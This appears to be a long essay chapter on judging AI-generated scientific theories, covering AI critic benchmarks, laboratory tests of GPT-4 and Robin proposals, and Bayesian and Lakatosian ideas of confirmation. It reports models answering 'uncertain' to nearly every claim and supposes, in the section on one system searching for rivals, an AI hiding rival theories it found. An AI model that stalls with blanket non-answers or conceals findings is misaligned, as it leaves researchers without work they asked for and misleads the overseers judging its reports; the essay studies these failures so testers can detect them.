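POPPER calculates its verdict by multiplication. In many other systems, language models give the verdict, with one agent proposing a claim and others criticising it or trying to refute it. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a 2026 benchmark, tested whether such pipelines filter out false claims. It used five language models on biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of scientific novelty.

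The benchmark's main measure was the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false. Often this rate couldn't be calculated because the models answered "uncertain" instead of accepting or rejecting claims. Suppose a pipeline receives 100 claims, 40 of them true. If it accepts only two, both true, its false discovery rate is zero even though it missed 38 true claims. If it accepts none, the rate is 0/0, which is undefined. A tester who looked only at this measure could mistake a pipeline that never decides anything for a very careful one.

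Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious in this way. GPT-5.4 instead labelled nearly every claim valid, with a false discovery rate of 75 per cent. When a pipeline accepts almost everything, its false discovery rate is close to the share of false claims it received, so the criticism had filtered out very few of them. Letting a model repeatedly refine its own answer raised the false discovery rate for every model in the benchmark.

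"Uncertain" can be the right answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) objects that most benchmarks require a definite verdict even when the evidence is ambiguous or incomplete. If a pipeline returns "uncertain" for the claims that the evidence can't settle, the tester knows which ones to send to a laboratory. This doesn't help if it returns "uncertain" for nearly every claim, so a tester should first run the pipeline on claims with known answers and publish both the share it decided and the share it got right.

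AI critics may also be worse at refuting claims than AI models are at proposing them. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents incorrect solutions to programming problems and asked for an input on which each solution fails. The best agents succeeded for fewer than 9 per cent of the solutions, although one of the models solved up to 48 per cent of the problems from scratch. Models have improved greatly since then, but agents still respond poorly to evidence. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 per cent of the 619 scientific reasoning tasks that researchers studied. The agents successfully used contrary evidence to change their output only 26 per cent of the time.

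These results concern verdicts on separate claims, so they don't show how any AI-proposed theory would do. They are a reason to set the criteria for success and failure in the submission, so that an AI judge has less room to be too cautious or too lenient.

### Tests in the laboratory

A new experiment can produce results that were not available to any model, but it is slow, and a failure can be hard to interpret. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the fault may lie in the procedure, the chemicals, the instrument or the analysis.

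Robots can make routine experiments much faster. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam, a machine that derived hypotheses from a computer model of yeast and tested them itself. It identified twelve genes responsible for particular chemical reactions in yeast. *Representation of research hypotheses* reports that Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments a day. It could do this only because its hypotheses all needed the same kind of test. When a theory requires a new kind of measurement, people still have to work out how to make it first.

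An AI system needs no laboratory when the experiment is a computer program, but someone still has to check the work. Jansen and colleagues cite CodeScientist, a system that runs experiments in code. A human expert examined its discoveries, and only 30 per cent passed code review and replication.

#### GPT-4's drug combinations

*Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first laboratory tests of a language model's hypotheses. The researchers asked GPT-4 for pairs of cheap, approved drugs that would harm a standard line of breast cancer cells but spare similar non-cancerous cells. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, made up entirely of drugs for other conditions, such as high cholesterol and worm infections. The researchers found none of these pairs in the cancer literature.

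Each pair's synergy score measured how much more the two drugs did together than the better one did alone. Three of the 12 pairs scored above both positive controls, which were pairs of established breast cancer drugs. Two more had positive scores, and the other seven had negative ones.

The controls were easy to beat. GPT-4 had chosen them, and the researchers acknowledged that it might have been wiser to choose the controls themselves. One control pair scored −2.59, below nine of the 12 proposals. The other scored 1.02 and included cyclophosphamide, which normally works only after the liver converts it and did little to the cells on its own. Both pairs could also be good treatments without synergy, since two effective drugs can be useful together even if neither strengthens the other.

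The study also didn't test randomly chosen pairs for comparison, so it is hard to know how risky the predictions were. If a quarter of random pairs from the same list of drugs beat the controls, a random set of 12 would include at least three such pairs 61 per cent of the time. If only one in twenty did, the chance would be about 2 per cent. Testing a few dozen random pairs in the same screen would have done much to show how risky the predictions were.

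The researchers then gave GPT-4 the results and asked for more combinations. Three of its four new pairs had positive synergy scores, but that is a lower standard than beating the controls, and the earlier results had already shown which drugs worked. In a final round, GPT-4 recommended three more pairs, including one that had failed in the first round.

GPT-4 gave a reason for each pair, but the best result shows that a pair may succeed even when the reason is wrong. The highest score, 4.83, went to the antifungal itraconazole with atenolol, a blood pressure drug. GPT-4 had explained that itraconazole would disrupt the cancer cells' membranes. Itraconazole disrupts fungal membranes by blocking production of ergosterol, which human cells don't make. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether mammalian cells produce ergosterol, it correctly said no. The pair may have worked for some other reason,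 or its score may have been partly luck. The second round of experiments did not include it, and another leading pair fell from 2.49 to 1.10 when the researchers repeated the test.

The experiments therefore tested a list of candidate treatments. Replacing every explanation with a different one would leave the 12 predictions unchanged, so their success can't support any of the explanations.

#### Robin and a disease of the retina

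A better-documented case, published in *Nature* in May 2026, is Robin, a group of AI agents from the research organisation FutureHouse. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), FutureHouse's own account, describes how Robin looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After reading the literature, Robin proposed that patients might benefit if a layer of cells behind the retina could be made to engulf more of the surrounding waste.

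Robin chose candidate drugs, and human researchers tested ten of them on cultured cells. One, Y-27632, increased the engulfing. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the drug affects, and found that it raised the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. In a second round of candidates, the best result came from ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma. Robin later proposed an experimental drug, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock. To FutureHouse's knowledge, nobody had suggested that mechanism before.

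Some of these predictions were riskier than others. Finding one active drug among ten is fairly ordinary for a screen of well-chosen candidates. Ripasudil blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632, so once Y-27632 worked, a biologist would have expected ripasudil to work too. The prediction about KL001 was riskier because it involved a different mechanism, although its risk also depends on how many other drugs Robin proposed and how they performed.

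Robin had something like a theory, that making these cells engulf more waste would help patients. But the tests on cultured cells could only show whether a drug increases the engulfing, so the results could all be correct even if ripasudil did nothing for patients' sight. Nature Asia notes that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Humans ran all the physical experiments, as they did in the other laboratory successes that *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) reviews.

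Robin's explanations of how the drugs work would be easier to test than its claim about patients. Robin noticed the change in ABCA1 only after seeing the data, so that result suggested an explanation but didn't test it. If the drug works through ABCA1, it should lose most of its effect in cells that lack the gene, which a rival explanation gives no reason to expect. Likewise, KL001 should do little for cells with a disabled daily clock.

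## What success and failure say about the untestable core

Suppose a laboratory sequences lineage L and finds the four genes in the predicted order. The membrane theory has passed a risky test, but this doesn't by itself show that a vanished partner probably supplied the genes, because the laboratory examined a present-day bacterium and nobody has observed the partner. The theory makes several claims, and the tester has to work out which of them the result supports, or which to blame if the genes are in the wrong order.

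### Claims that share the credit without earning it

Philosophers call an extreme version of this difficulty the problem of irrelevant conjunction. On a simple view of evidence, a successful prediction supports any theory that implies it. If the membrane theory implies the gene order, it still does when combined with the claim that Mars once had life, because adding a claim to a theory removes none of its consequences. Sequencing L and finding that order would then support a theory that includes the claim about Mars. Lakatos's tacking paradox has the same source, and Bayesians have tried to improve on his answer to it.

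Let H be the membrane theory, X the claim about Mars and E the predicted gene order. As before, H starts with a probability of 5 per cent, and E has a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.05 if it is false. Suppose X has a probability of 40 per cent and no connection with membranes.

| Claim | Before the test | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| H | 5% | 46% |
| H and X | 2% | 18% |
| X | 40% | 40% |

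The probability of the combined theory rises from 2 to 18 per cent, but the probability of life on Mars stays the same. A tester who heard only that "the theory" had become more probable might easily think that life on Mars had too.

*Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence* (Hawthorne and Fitelson, 2004) gives the main Bayesian reply. It calls X an irrelevant conjunct if P(E | H and X) = P(E | H), meaning that adding X to H does not change the probability of the result. Hawthorne and Fitelson proved that a success then supports H more than it supports the combination, unless H already makes X certain. In the example, the probability of H rises by 41 percentage points and that of the combination by 16. The likelihood ratio is 16 for H and about 11 for the combination.

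They concede that the success still supports the combined theory. Their reply also depends on how one measures support. If one divides the probability after the test by the probability before it, both theories score about 9.1, so adding the irrelevant claim doesn't lower the score. *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* objects that such replies soften the conflict with people's intuitions without removing it.

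In *Irrelevant Conjunction*, Crupi and Tentori found a more troublesome version of the problem when predictions fail. If the four genes are out of order, the probability of H falls from 5 to 1.1 per cent, a loss of 3.9 points. The probability of the combination falls from 2 to 0.4 per cent, a loss of 1.6 points, and its likelihood ratio is slightly closer to 1. By the measures that Hawthorne and Fitelson relied on, the failure therefore counts less against the combination than against H alone. A system could seem to limit the damage from every failure by adding irrelevant claims to its theory.

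A tester can avoid both problems by reporting each claim's probability separately. The padded theory is less probable than H before and after the test, whatever the result, and the claim about Mars stays at 40 per cent.

No AI system is likely to add Mars to a theory of membranes. A claim that seems to belong in the theory is more dangerous, and Hawthorne and Fitelson's definition covers such claims too. In one of their examples, H is the claim that a coin is fair, E is heads on the first toss and X is heads on the second. H affects the probability of X, but anyone who already assumes H learns nothing more about the first toss by adding X. Whenever X is irrelevant in this sense,

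P(H and X | E) = P(X | H) × P(H | E)

The right-hand side can never exceed P(X | H). If the untestable core is an irrelevant conjunct with P(X | H) = 0.3, the probability of the whole theory can't rise above 30 per cent, however many of H's predictions succeed. The tester therefore needs to know whether the vanished partner contributes anything to the prediction about L.

### Fresnel's bright spot

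Physicists have already trusted a core of this kind because of a spectacular success. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted an essay on how light spreads around obstacles to the Académie des sciences in Paris. He treated light as waves in the ether, an invisible medium that he thought filled all space. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, favoured the particle theory of light. Silver (2026) recounts in *Right on Spot* that Poisson tried to disprove Fresnel's theory by deriving the absurd consequence that the shadow of a round object should have a bright spot at its centre. François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot.

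The story is usually told a little too neatly. According to Physics World, two scientists had noticed the spot a century earlier without knowing what to make of it, so the prediction had use-novelty but not strict temporal novelty. The Académie des sciences notes that some historians doubt the success converted as many people as legend has it, and that supporters of the particle theory remained active for years. Still, hardly anyone without Fresnel's theory would have expected light in the middle of a shadow, so the prediction was very risky.

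Physicists later gave up the ether. A tester who believed in it because of the bright spot would have been wrong, even though the prediction of the spot was novel, risky and correct.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggested in 1993 that only the parts of a theory that scientists actually use to derive a successful prediction deserve credit for it. He called these working posits, and thought that the ether was not one of them. In 1999 Stathis Psillos proposed a test for finding the parts that matter, which Leconte, in *Predictive success, partial truth and skeptical realism*, applies to the bright spot. Let H be the claim in question, H′ the theory's other claims, A the auxiliary assumptions and P the prediction. H earns credit for P if

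1. H, H′ and A together imply P,
2. H′ and A alone do not, and
3. no other available claim that is consistent with H′ and A could replace H in the derivation.

Psillos required any replacement for a claim to have independent motivation. Otherwise a critic could write the prediction into the replacement, and no claim would ever get credit for it. His example of an idle claim was Newton's belief that the centre of mass of the universe is at absolute rest, which contributed nothing to Newton's successes.

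Leconte found that the test's result depends on which derivation of the bright spot is used. In his own short derivation, Fresnel divided the wave passing the object into rings of equal area, chosen so that light from neighbouring rings arrives half a wave out of step and cancels. He ignored the outermost ring because its light arrives at such a slant. That left half the vibration from the ring next to the object's edge. A wave passing through a very large opening leaves the same amount, so the centre of the shadow should be as bright as if the object weren't there. To calculate brightness from vibration, Fresnel used the square of the speed of the ether's particles.

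Poisson's calculation hasn't survived, but he started from Fresnel's integrals, which add up the light arriving from every part of the wave. His derivation takes brightness to be the square of the wave's amplitude, whatever is vibrating, so the ether is dispensable, as Kitcher thought. But the integrals, which later physicists kept, are dispensable too, because Fresnel had derived the spot without them. Both derivations treat light from infinitely distant parts of the wave as exactly zero. This is a mathematical fiction, but it would earn credit under Psillos's test because neither derivation works without it.

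Preferring Poisson's derivation because its ingredients survived means using later physics to decide what the success supported in 1819. A tester can't do that with a new theory. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has raised this objection to the whole approach. Nineteenth-century physicists did not think the ether was idle, because they could not see how waves could exist without something to carry them. If they had applied Psillos's third condition, they would have found no acceptable replacement for the ether and given it full credit.

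A claim can be false even if it is needed to derive an accurate result. In 1882 Gustav Kirchhoff derived a very accurate formula for the light that passes through an opening in a screen. He assumed that the light in the opening is the same as it would be without the screen, and that there is no light immediately behind the screen. Mathematicians later showed that these assumptions contradict each other.

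Comparing derivations is still useful. Leconte considered crediting only what Fresnel's and Poisson's derivations share, and thought too little would remain. But both of Leconte's lists of ingredients include Huygens's principle, the rule that every point on a wave acts as a source of new waves, and they don't both include the ether. So in this case, even in 1819, the comparison would have favored the principle, which physicists kept, over the ether.

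### Could a theory without the partner predict the same order?

Psillos's third condition lets the tester ask, before anyone sequences L, which part of the core the prediction needs. An earlier check replaced the core with the claim that the genes came from the mitochondrion's ancestor, which should make the predicted order disappear. If it does, something in the core contributes to the prediction. But the core combines two ideas, that the genes came from a relative of L and that this relative lived inside the ancestor as a partner. To find out which one matters, the tester should replace the core with the weakest claim from which the prediction still follows.

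Biologists have found genes that some single-celled organisms seem to have acquired from the bacteria they eat. Suppose the ancestor ate a relative of L, rather than keeping it as a partner, and retained the stretch of its DNA that carried the four genes. The system's derivation still works, because it requires the genes to have travelled together from a relative of L and doesn't depend on how long the donor survived inside the ancestor. This theory also satisfies Psillos's demand for independent motivation.

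The earlier estimates left out this rival. If the tester gives it the same starting probability as the partner theory, 5 per cent, and keeps the baseline for everything else at 0.05, the probability of the partner theory after a success is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.32

It was 46 per cent without the rival. A second success of the same kind would raise the probability of each theory to 48 per cent, but such successes could never take either above 50 per cent, because the predictions they share support both equally.

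The system needs a prediction that the meal theory gives no reason to make if it is to earn credit for the partner. A partner that lived inside the ancestor for many thousands of generations would probably have passed on many genes, as the mitochondrion's ancestor did. Complex cells should then contain dozens of other genes whose closest relatives are in L's lineage, including many that have nothing to do with membranes. A supporter of the meal theory could answer that the ancestor ate such bacteria all the time. But if the ancestor acquired genes from its food, they probably came from many kinds of bacteria, so the two theories would still differ on how many of the genes trace back to L's lineage.

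Physicists took most of a century to learn to do without the ether. A second AI system could propose hundreds of versions of the membrane theory without the partner in an afternoon, and the tester could check whether any implies the predicted order. If one does, the prediction's success is not evidence for the partner over that version. If none does, the success supports the partner only against the alternatives that somebody has thought of, as was true of the ether in 1819.

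### What a failed prediction refutes

Now suppose the genes are in the wrong order. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation, so logic alone can't settle whether the core or an auxiliary assumption is at fault.

Probabilities can give some guidance. Suppose the core C and one auxiliary assumption A, that L has kept its original gene order, jointly guarantee the predicted result. If either is false, the result has a probability of 0.05. A starts at 50 per cent, and its truth doesn't depend on C. A failure then has very different effects on a core that scientists already trust and on one that they don't:

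| | Core before | Core after | Assumption before | Assumption after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted core | 90% | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| Unproven core | 5% | 2.6% | 50% | 49% |

By the 1840s, Newton's law of gravitation had a century and a half of successes, so astronomers could reasonably blame an auxiliary assumption when a planet strayed from its calculated path. The membrane theory has no such record. The failure roughly halves the probability that the vanished partner existed and gives little reason to doubt that L kept its gene order.

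### Neptune and Vulcan

When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that astronomers already knew of every large planet. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and John Couch Adams did similar work in England. In September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune from Berlin on the first night of his search, less than one degree from Le Verrier's predicted position. Planets stay close to a single line around the sky, so a random guess along that line would have come this close only about one time in 180.

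Even this success didn't support everything Le Verrier had claimed. He had put the planet about 36 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, but Neptune is only about 30 times as far. He was right about its direction in 1846 but wrong about much of its orbit.

When Le Verrier reported the anomaly in Mercury's orbit in 1859, he tried the same remedy, proposing one or more bodies between Mercury and the sun. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, told him he had seen a small dark disc cross the sun that year. Le Verrier believed him, and astronomers began to search for the planet, which they called Vulcan. They watched the sun on the dates when Vulcan should have crossed it again, and scanned the sky around it during eclipses. A few astronomers reported sightings, but nobody could confirm them.

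Le Verrier's proposals of Neptune and Vulcan were equally respectable when he made them. Each kept the core, changed one assumption and predicted an unexpected planet. In Lakatos's terms, both made theoretical progress, but only the Neptune proposal made empirical progress. A tester who judged them only by their form, or by Le Verrier's record, would have trusted the Vulcan proposal at least as much as the Neptune one.

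The later repairs were worse. Some astronomers replaced the planet with a swarm of bodies too small to see individually, and others with clouds of dust whose density they could choose to suit Mercury. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed changing the core. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and Hall raised the exponent from 2 to about 2.00000016. He picked that number to fit Mercury, but it turned out to conflict with the moon's motion. The anomaly remained until Einstein explained it in 1915.

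### How long a defender may keep repairing

Lakatos's rule requires a repair to yield new predictions, some of which must come true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that repairs should not be random. In the best cases they follow a plan based on the core, as when Newton's law led astronomers to look for Neptune.

The membrane example shows why an ad hoc change doesn't make a theory more probable under this rule. The tester gave the theory a 0.2 chance of failing even if it were true, and that figure already included the possibility that something had shuffled L's genes. After the failure, the theory's probability is about 1 per cent. A defender who now says that the genes must have been shuffled is picking out part of that 1 per cent, which doesn't increase it. The theory can recover with the mobile-DNA repair described earlier, because finding the original gene order in a sister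 lineage, with a likelihood ratio of 16, would raise its probability from 1 to about 15 per cent.

Lakatos did not say how long a defender may go on without such a success. Paul Feyerabend made this a central objection in *Consolations for the Specialist* and later writings. If scientists must abandon a theory as soon as it stops making progress, they will abandon some that would have recovered. If they may wait, the rule sets no point at which they must stop, and Feyerabend thought this made it hardly different from having no rule.

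A theory's failures don't always show that its core is wrong. If the Earth circles the sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but astronomers could not detect the shift until 1838. His supporters said the stars were too far away, which must have sounded like an excuse, but they were right. Lakatos's own judgement could also mislead. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, working closely with him, argued that attempts to explain group differences in intelligence-test scores by environment were a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen enormously from one generation to the next, far too quickly for heredity to explain.

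Lakatos replied that his rule was for appraising theories, not for telling scientists what to work on. Defenders could persist with a degenerating programme if they admitted how badly it was doing. Feyerabend thought this left the rule with no force, and it probably is too weak to guide a funding agency. But a tester only has to decide whether to trust the system's theory now, not whether the system may keep working on it, and can withhold trust until the theory's predictions succeed.

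### When revising a theory costs almost nothing

Le Verrier's calculations for Neptune took months. An AI system can revise a theory and derive a new prediction within minutes, so there is a serious risk that some of its predictions will succeed by luck.

Suppose the core is false and each revised version makes one risky prediction, with a 5 per cent chance of success. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of n versions passes is

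1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Versions tested | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 45 | 90% |

A human theorist might have produced three versions before giving up. With twenty versions, a false core is more likely than not to yield a successful risky prediction. In such a series, every version predicts something new, as Lakatos required, and the last version's prediction comes true, so by his rule the series has made both theoretical and empirical progress.

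The tester's first protection is a public record of every version, including the failures. Suppose that a version built on a true core would succeed with a probability of 0.25, since the system may easily choose the wrong auxiliary assumptions, and that a version built on a false core would succeed with a probability of 0.05. A tester who sees only the twentieth version, which passed, will multiply the odds of the core by 0.25/0.05 = 5 and raise its probability from 5 to 21 per cent. A tester who also knows about the nineteen failures will multiply the odds by

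(0.75 / 0.95)¹⁹ × 5 ≈ 0.056

which lowers the core to about 0.3 per cent. The same success that impressed the tester with the partial record comes at the end of a series that counts heavily against the vanished partner.

A defender may object that the versions are not independent, because the system learned from each failure and made the twentieth version much better than the first. The objection is fair, and testing the twentieth version on a new prediction would settle it. If the system has found the right assumptions, that prediction should succeed too, whereas a version that passed by luck has only a 5 per cent chance of passing again.

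Each version also needs its predictions tested on something nobody has measured, such as the sister lineage, because the result that prompted a revision can't count in its favour. Any other versions the system first tried against a private database should be recorded as well.

Finally, the tester should raise the threshold as versions accumulate. The earlier limit on luck, a chance of at most 1/K of reaching a likelihood ratio of K against a correct rival, allows the tester to set a threshold of 20 × n × (n + 1) for version n. Since 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + ... adds up to 1, the chance that any version ever passes by luck is at most 1/20, even if the system never stops revising. With predictions like the one about L, which have a ratio of 16 each, the requirement grows slowly:

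| Version | Ratio required | Successes needed if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 |
| 4 | 400 | 3 |
| 20 | 8,400 | 4 |

A true theory that started with a bad assumption can still pass on its twentieth version, but it needs two more successes than it would have on its first. A failure along the way multiplies the running ratio by 0.21, so the theory may need a few more tests.

The developer can easily avoid a rising threshold by presenting version 21 as version 1 of a new theory. The tester should therefore count all submissions with the same core as versions of one theory. Any submission in which a vanished partner supplied the membrane genes belongs to the same series, whatever its title and whichever system wrote it.

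## When no risky prediction can be tested in time

A tester who trusts a theory only after it has passed risky tests may take a very long time to accept a true one. Copernicus's theory predicted a yearly shift in the positions of the nearest stars, but astronomers didn't detect it for nearly three centuries. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists detected them in 2015.

People could trust both theories sooner than that, because each had other consequences they could test. General relativity passed the eclipse test in 1919. In the 1720s James Bradley noticed that all the stars seem to move slightly over the year because the Earth is moving. This was a century before anyone measured the shift that Copernicus's critics had asked for. A tester should therefore look for the risky prediction that somebody can check soonest, which may not be the most famous one.

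Some scientists trusted these theories even earlier and were right. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, notes that Kepler trusted Copernicus's theory before its predictions were better than Ptolemy's. But people remember such cases because the theories turned out well. Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices also seemed compelling, and it was wrong. A tester in Kepler's position would have had no sure way to tell whether Copernicus's theory would succeed or fail as Kelvin's later did.

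The requirement also favours theories whose consequences appear quickly. A theory about what a drug does within a week can meet it in a few months, but an equally good theory about what causes a disease fifty years later cannot. Developers who want their systems' theories accepted would have a reason to prefer questions that can be answered quickly.

### Three reasons for a missing test

Sometimes a test exists but is too slow or expensive. Suppose an AI system proposes that a common childhood virus causes a form of dementia fifty years later. A vaccine against the virus already exists, but a large trial would take half a century to show whether it prevents the dementia. Meanwhile, the only factory that makes the vaccine will close unless a health agency places an order this year. More money would not shorten the wait for the disease to appear, although the agency might find an earlier sign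 of it to measure.

In other cases, no available instrument can test the theory's distinctive consequences. String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and aims to unite gravity with the other forces, is one example. Funding alone can't make the test possible, but physicists can look for a different consequence to test or wait for better instruments.

Conceptual claims may imply no observations. For example, an AI system might argue for a definition of what it means for a machine to have a goal. If two people agree on everything a machine will do and disagree only about whether it has a goal, no experiment on the machine will settle the question.

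### The argument over string theory

In *Defend the integrity of physics*, Ellis and Silk (2014) argued that a theory must be testable to count as science. They were responding to physicists who thought string theory must contain some truth because nothing else seemed able to unify the forces. The theory needs extra dimensions, which are wound too tightly to be detected by any particle collider that could feasibly be built. It also relies on a symmetry which implies that every known kind of particle has an undiscovered partner. The Large Hadron Collider had found no partners, but Ellis and Silk pointed out that defenders could always say they were too heavy for it to produce.

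They proposed asking a theory's supporters what evidence would persuade them to abandon it. If no evidence would, they would not call the theory scientific. This is a good question to put to an AI system, but a tester can't judge from the answer how probable the theory is. A theory could be true even if no feasible observation would refute it, and being testable doesn't make a theory true.

The philosopher Richard Dawid argued in a 2013 book that physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory before testing it. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid, 2017) restates three. Scientists may have searched hard for alternatives and found none. Similar theories in the same field may have done well when tested. A theory built to solve one problem may also unexpectedly explain others.

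His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. Physicists had strong confidence in the general mechanism before they discovered the Higgs particle in 2012, largely because they knew of no other satisfactory account. They were much less confident in any particular version of it.

The dispute is partly about the word "confirm". Bayesians say evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all, while many physicists use the word only for evidence strong enough to settle the matter. Ellis and Silk read Dawid as saying that string theory should be taken as valid. But Dawid says that arguments of this kind have never conclusively confirmed a theory in any science, and he doesn't expect them to in physics.

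Rovelli accepts that scientists need such arguments to decide which ideas to develop, but thinks the arguments can't make a theory reliable. He also argues that string theory has alternatives. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, a rival theory, consider it the only option because they start from different assumptions. In his view, any theory is the only option under suitable assumptions, and those assumptions may be wrong. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) adds that cautious scientists usually claim only that a theory is the best of the known alternatives.

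Dawid gave a strong reply in the journal *Inference*. Even a theory that has passed many tests could have a rival nobody has thought of that fits the same results. Scientists who trust such a theory already assume that these rivals are few. If observations about the search for rivals can support that assumption after a test, it would be odd to give them no weight before one.

### What a failed search for rivals can show

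Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, turned the first of these reasons into a theorem. Let T be the claim that a theory agrees with all past and future observations, and F the fact that scientists have looked for an alternative without finding one. F depends on two things, the number of alternatives that exist and how hard they are to find. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

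1. Once one knows how many alternatives exist, F says nothing more about T.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the search, which includes the searchers' skill and resources.
3. Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and a harder search never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes T more likely.
5. The number of alternatives makes some real difference, both to T and to the chance of finding one.

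It then follows that

P(T | F) > P(T)

so the failed search raises the probability of the theory. This holds even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, provided one isn't certain that there are.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a theory, T, has no rivals. T's probability is 90 per cent if it has no rivals and 10 per cent if it has some, so it starts at 18 per cent overall. A search for rivals always fails if there are none, and the table shows how a failed search changes T's probability for searchers of different skill.

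| Searchers | Chance of missing every rival | Probability of T after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 52% |
| Equally likely to be good or poor | 50% | 25% |
| Poor | 90% | 19% |

In the middle row, the failed search raises the probability of the theory by about 7 percentage points, but it also raises the probability that the search was done by poor searchers from 50 to 83 per cent. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may support the theory less than it supports the claim that the question is too hard for current science.

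Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, therefore objects that the theorem can't guarantee more than negligible support. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the starting probabilities needed for substantial support are plausible in a successful field. This reply relies heavily on his second argument. If physicists have repeatedly trusted theories that seemed to have no rivals, and tests have confirmed those theories, the physicists are probably good at finding rivals when they exist.

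### When one system does the searching

Dawid's argument was about a whole community of physicists, some of whom would have become famous by finding a rival to the leading theory. An AI system that proposes the membrane theory has much less reason to look hard for alternatives, and it may not report the ones it finds. In the example above, suppose a good searcher conceals a discovered rival half of the time. Its report that it found none then raises the theory's probability from 18 to 23 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if it always reported its findings.

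A system might also be more likely to withhold rivals when it has evidence that its own theory is weak. Its report would then depend on more than the number of alternatives, which violates the theorem's first assumption. A report of no rivals could even count against the theory.

Asking several AI systems for rival theories may not solve the problem, because they may all overlook the same ones. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compared ten hypotheses from one language model with ten from ten different models. On one set of papers, the effective number of distinct hypotheses rose only from 2.9 with one model to 3.6 with ten. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with human papers in the same research areas. The AI ideas had a breadth score of 0.554, and the human papers 0.599. Ideas from different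 models scored 0.570, which closed only about a third of the gap.

These measurements may exaggerate the problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined an earlier claim that language models give nearly the same answers to open-ended questions. In the original example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers formed two main clusters. The new study found more than two clusters in each of the 12 topics it examined, and criticized the original work for not measuring how similar human answers are. The same criticism applies to the comparison of ten models, because a score of 3.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what ten human researchers in the same field would have scored. The study of breadth did include a human comparison, and found a modest difference.

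It would be better to measure how well a system finds rival theories. *HypoSpace* (2025) does this with artificial problems for which researchers can list every valid answer, such as all the causal diagrams that fit a set of observations. It measures how many of a model's answers are valid, how many are distinct and what share of the full list the model recovers. If a system regularly stops after finding two of ten valid diagrams, its failure to find a rival to its own theory is weak evidence that none exists.

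A system that does well on small diagrams may not do well in biology. A more realistic test would use scientific questions for which a serious rival theory was published after the system's training ended. The tester would give the system only the earlier papers, ask it for alternatives and count how often it proposes the later theory. To widen the search, the tester could also use models with different training data and methods, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends. Another option is a method like the one in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which looks for coherent combinations of ideas that researchers are less likely to think of.

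Finding a rival theory is more informative than failing to find one, because the tester can check whether the rival explains the known results. An AI system that can generate fifty accounts of the membranes is therefore much more useful for refuting the claim that a theory has no alternatives than for supporting it.

Even a successful no-alternatives argument would not support the core of some theories. Dawid and colleagues count two theories as one if they make exactly the same predictions. If two accounts of the vanished partner differ only in ways that no observation could reveal, the argument can't support one over the other. Dawid also limits the argument to theories with observable consequences, so it gives no support to a purely conceptual claim.

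### Research that can only be argued about

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided research by how people can evaluate it, in an essay about using AI systems for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguished three kinds:

- In "number go up" research, a clear measurement shows whether the work succeeded, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text.
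- In normal science, people judge experiments, interpretations and mathematics, and ask what new predictions a hypothesis makes.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue about the work when they need to judge it.

Despite its brilliant new concepts, Einstein's theory of relativity is normal science rather than conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A forecast for 2060 is conceptual research in 2026, even though it will eventually prove right or wrong. So a theory that can't be tested until after a decision is due can be as hard to judge at the time of the decision as one that can't be tested at all.

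Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy and politics, where disagreements persist for generations. He therefore wants to start by automating research that people can test, then use that research to improve methods for judging the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can arrive at those results with the system's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.

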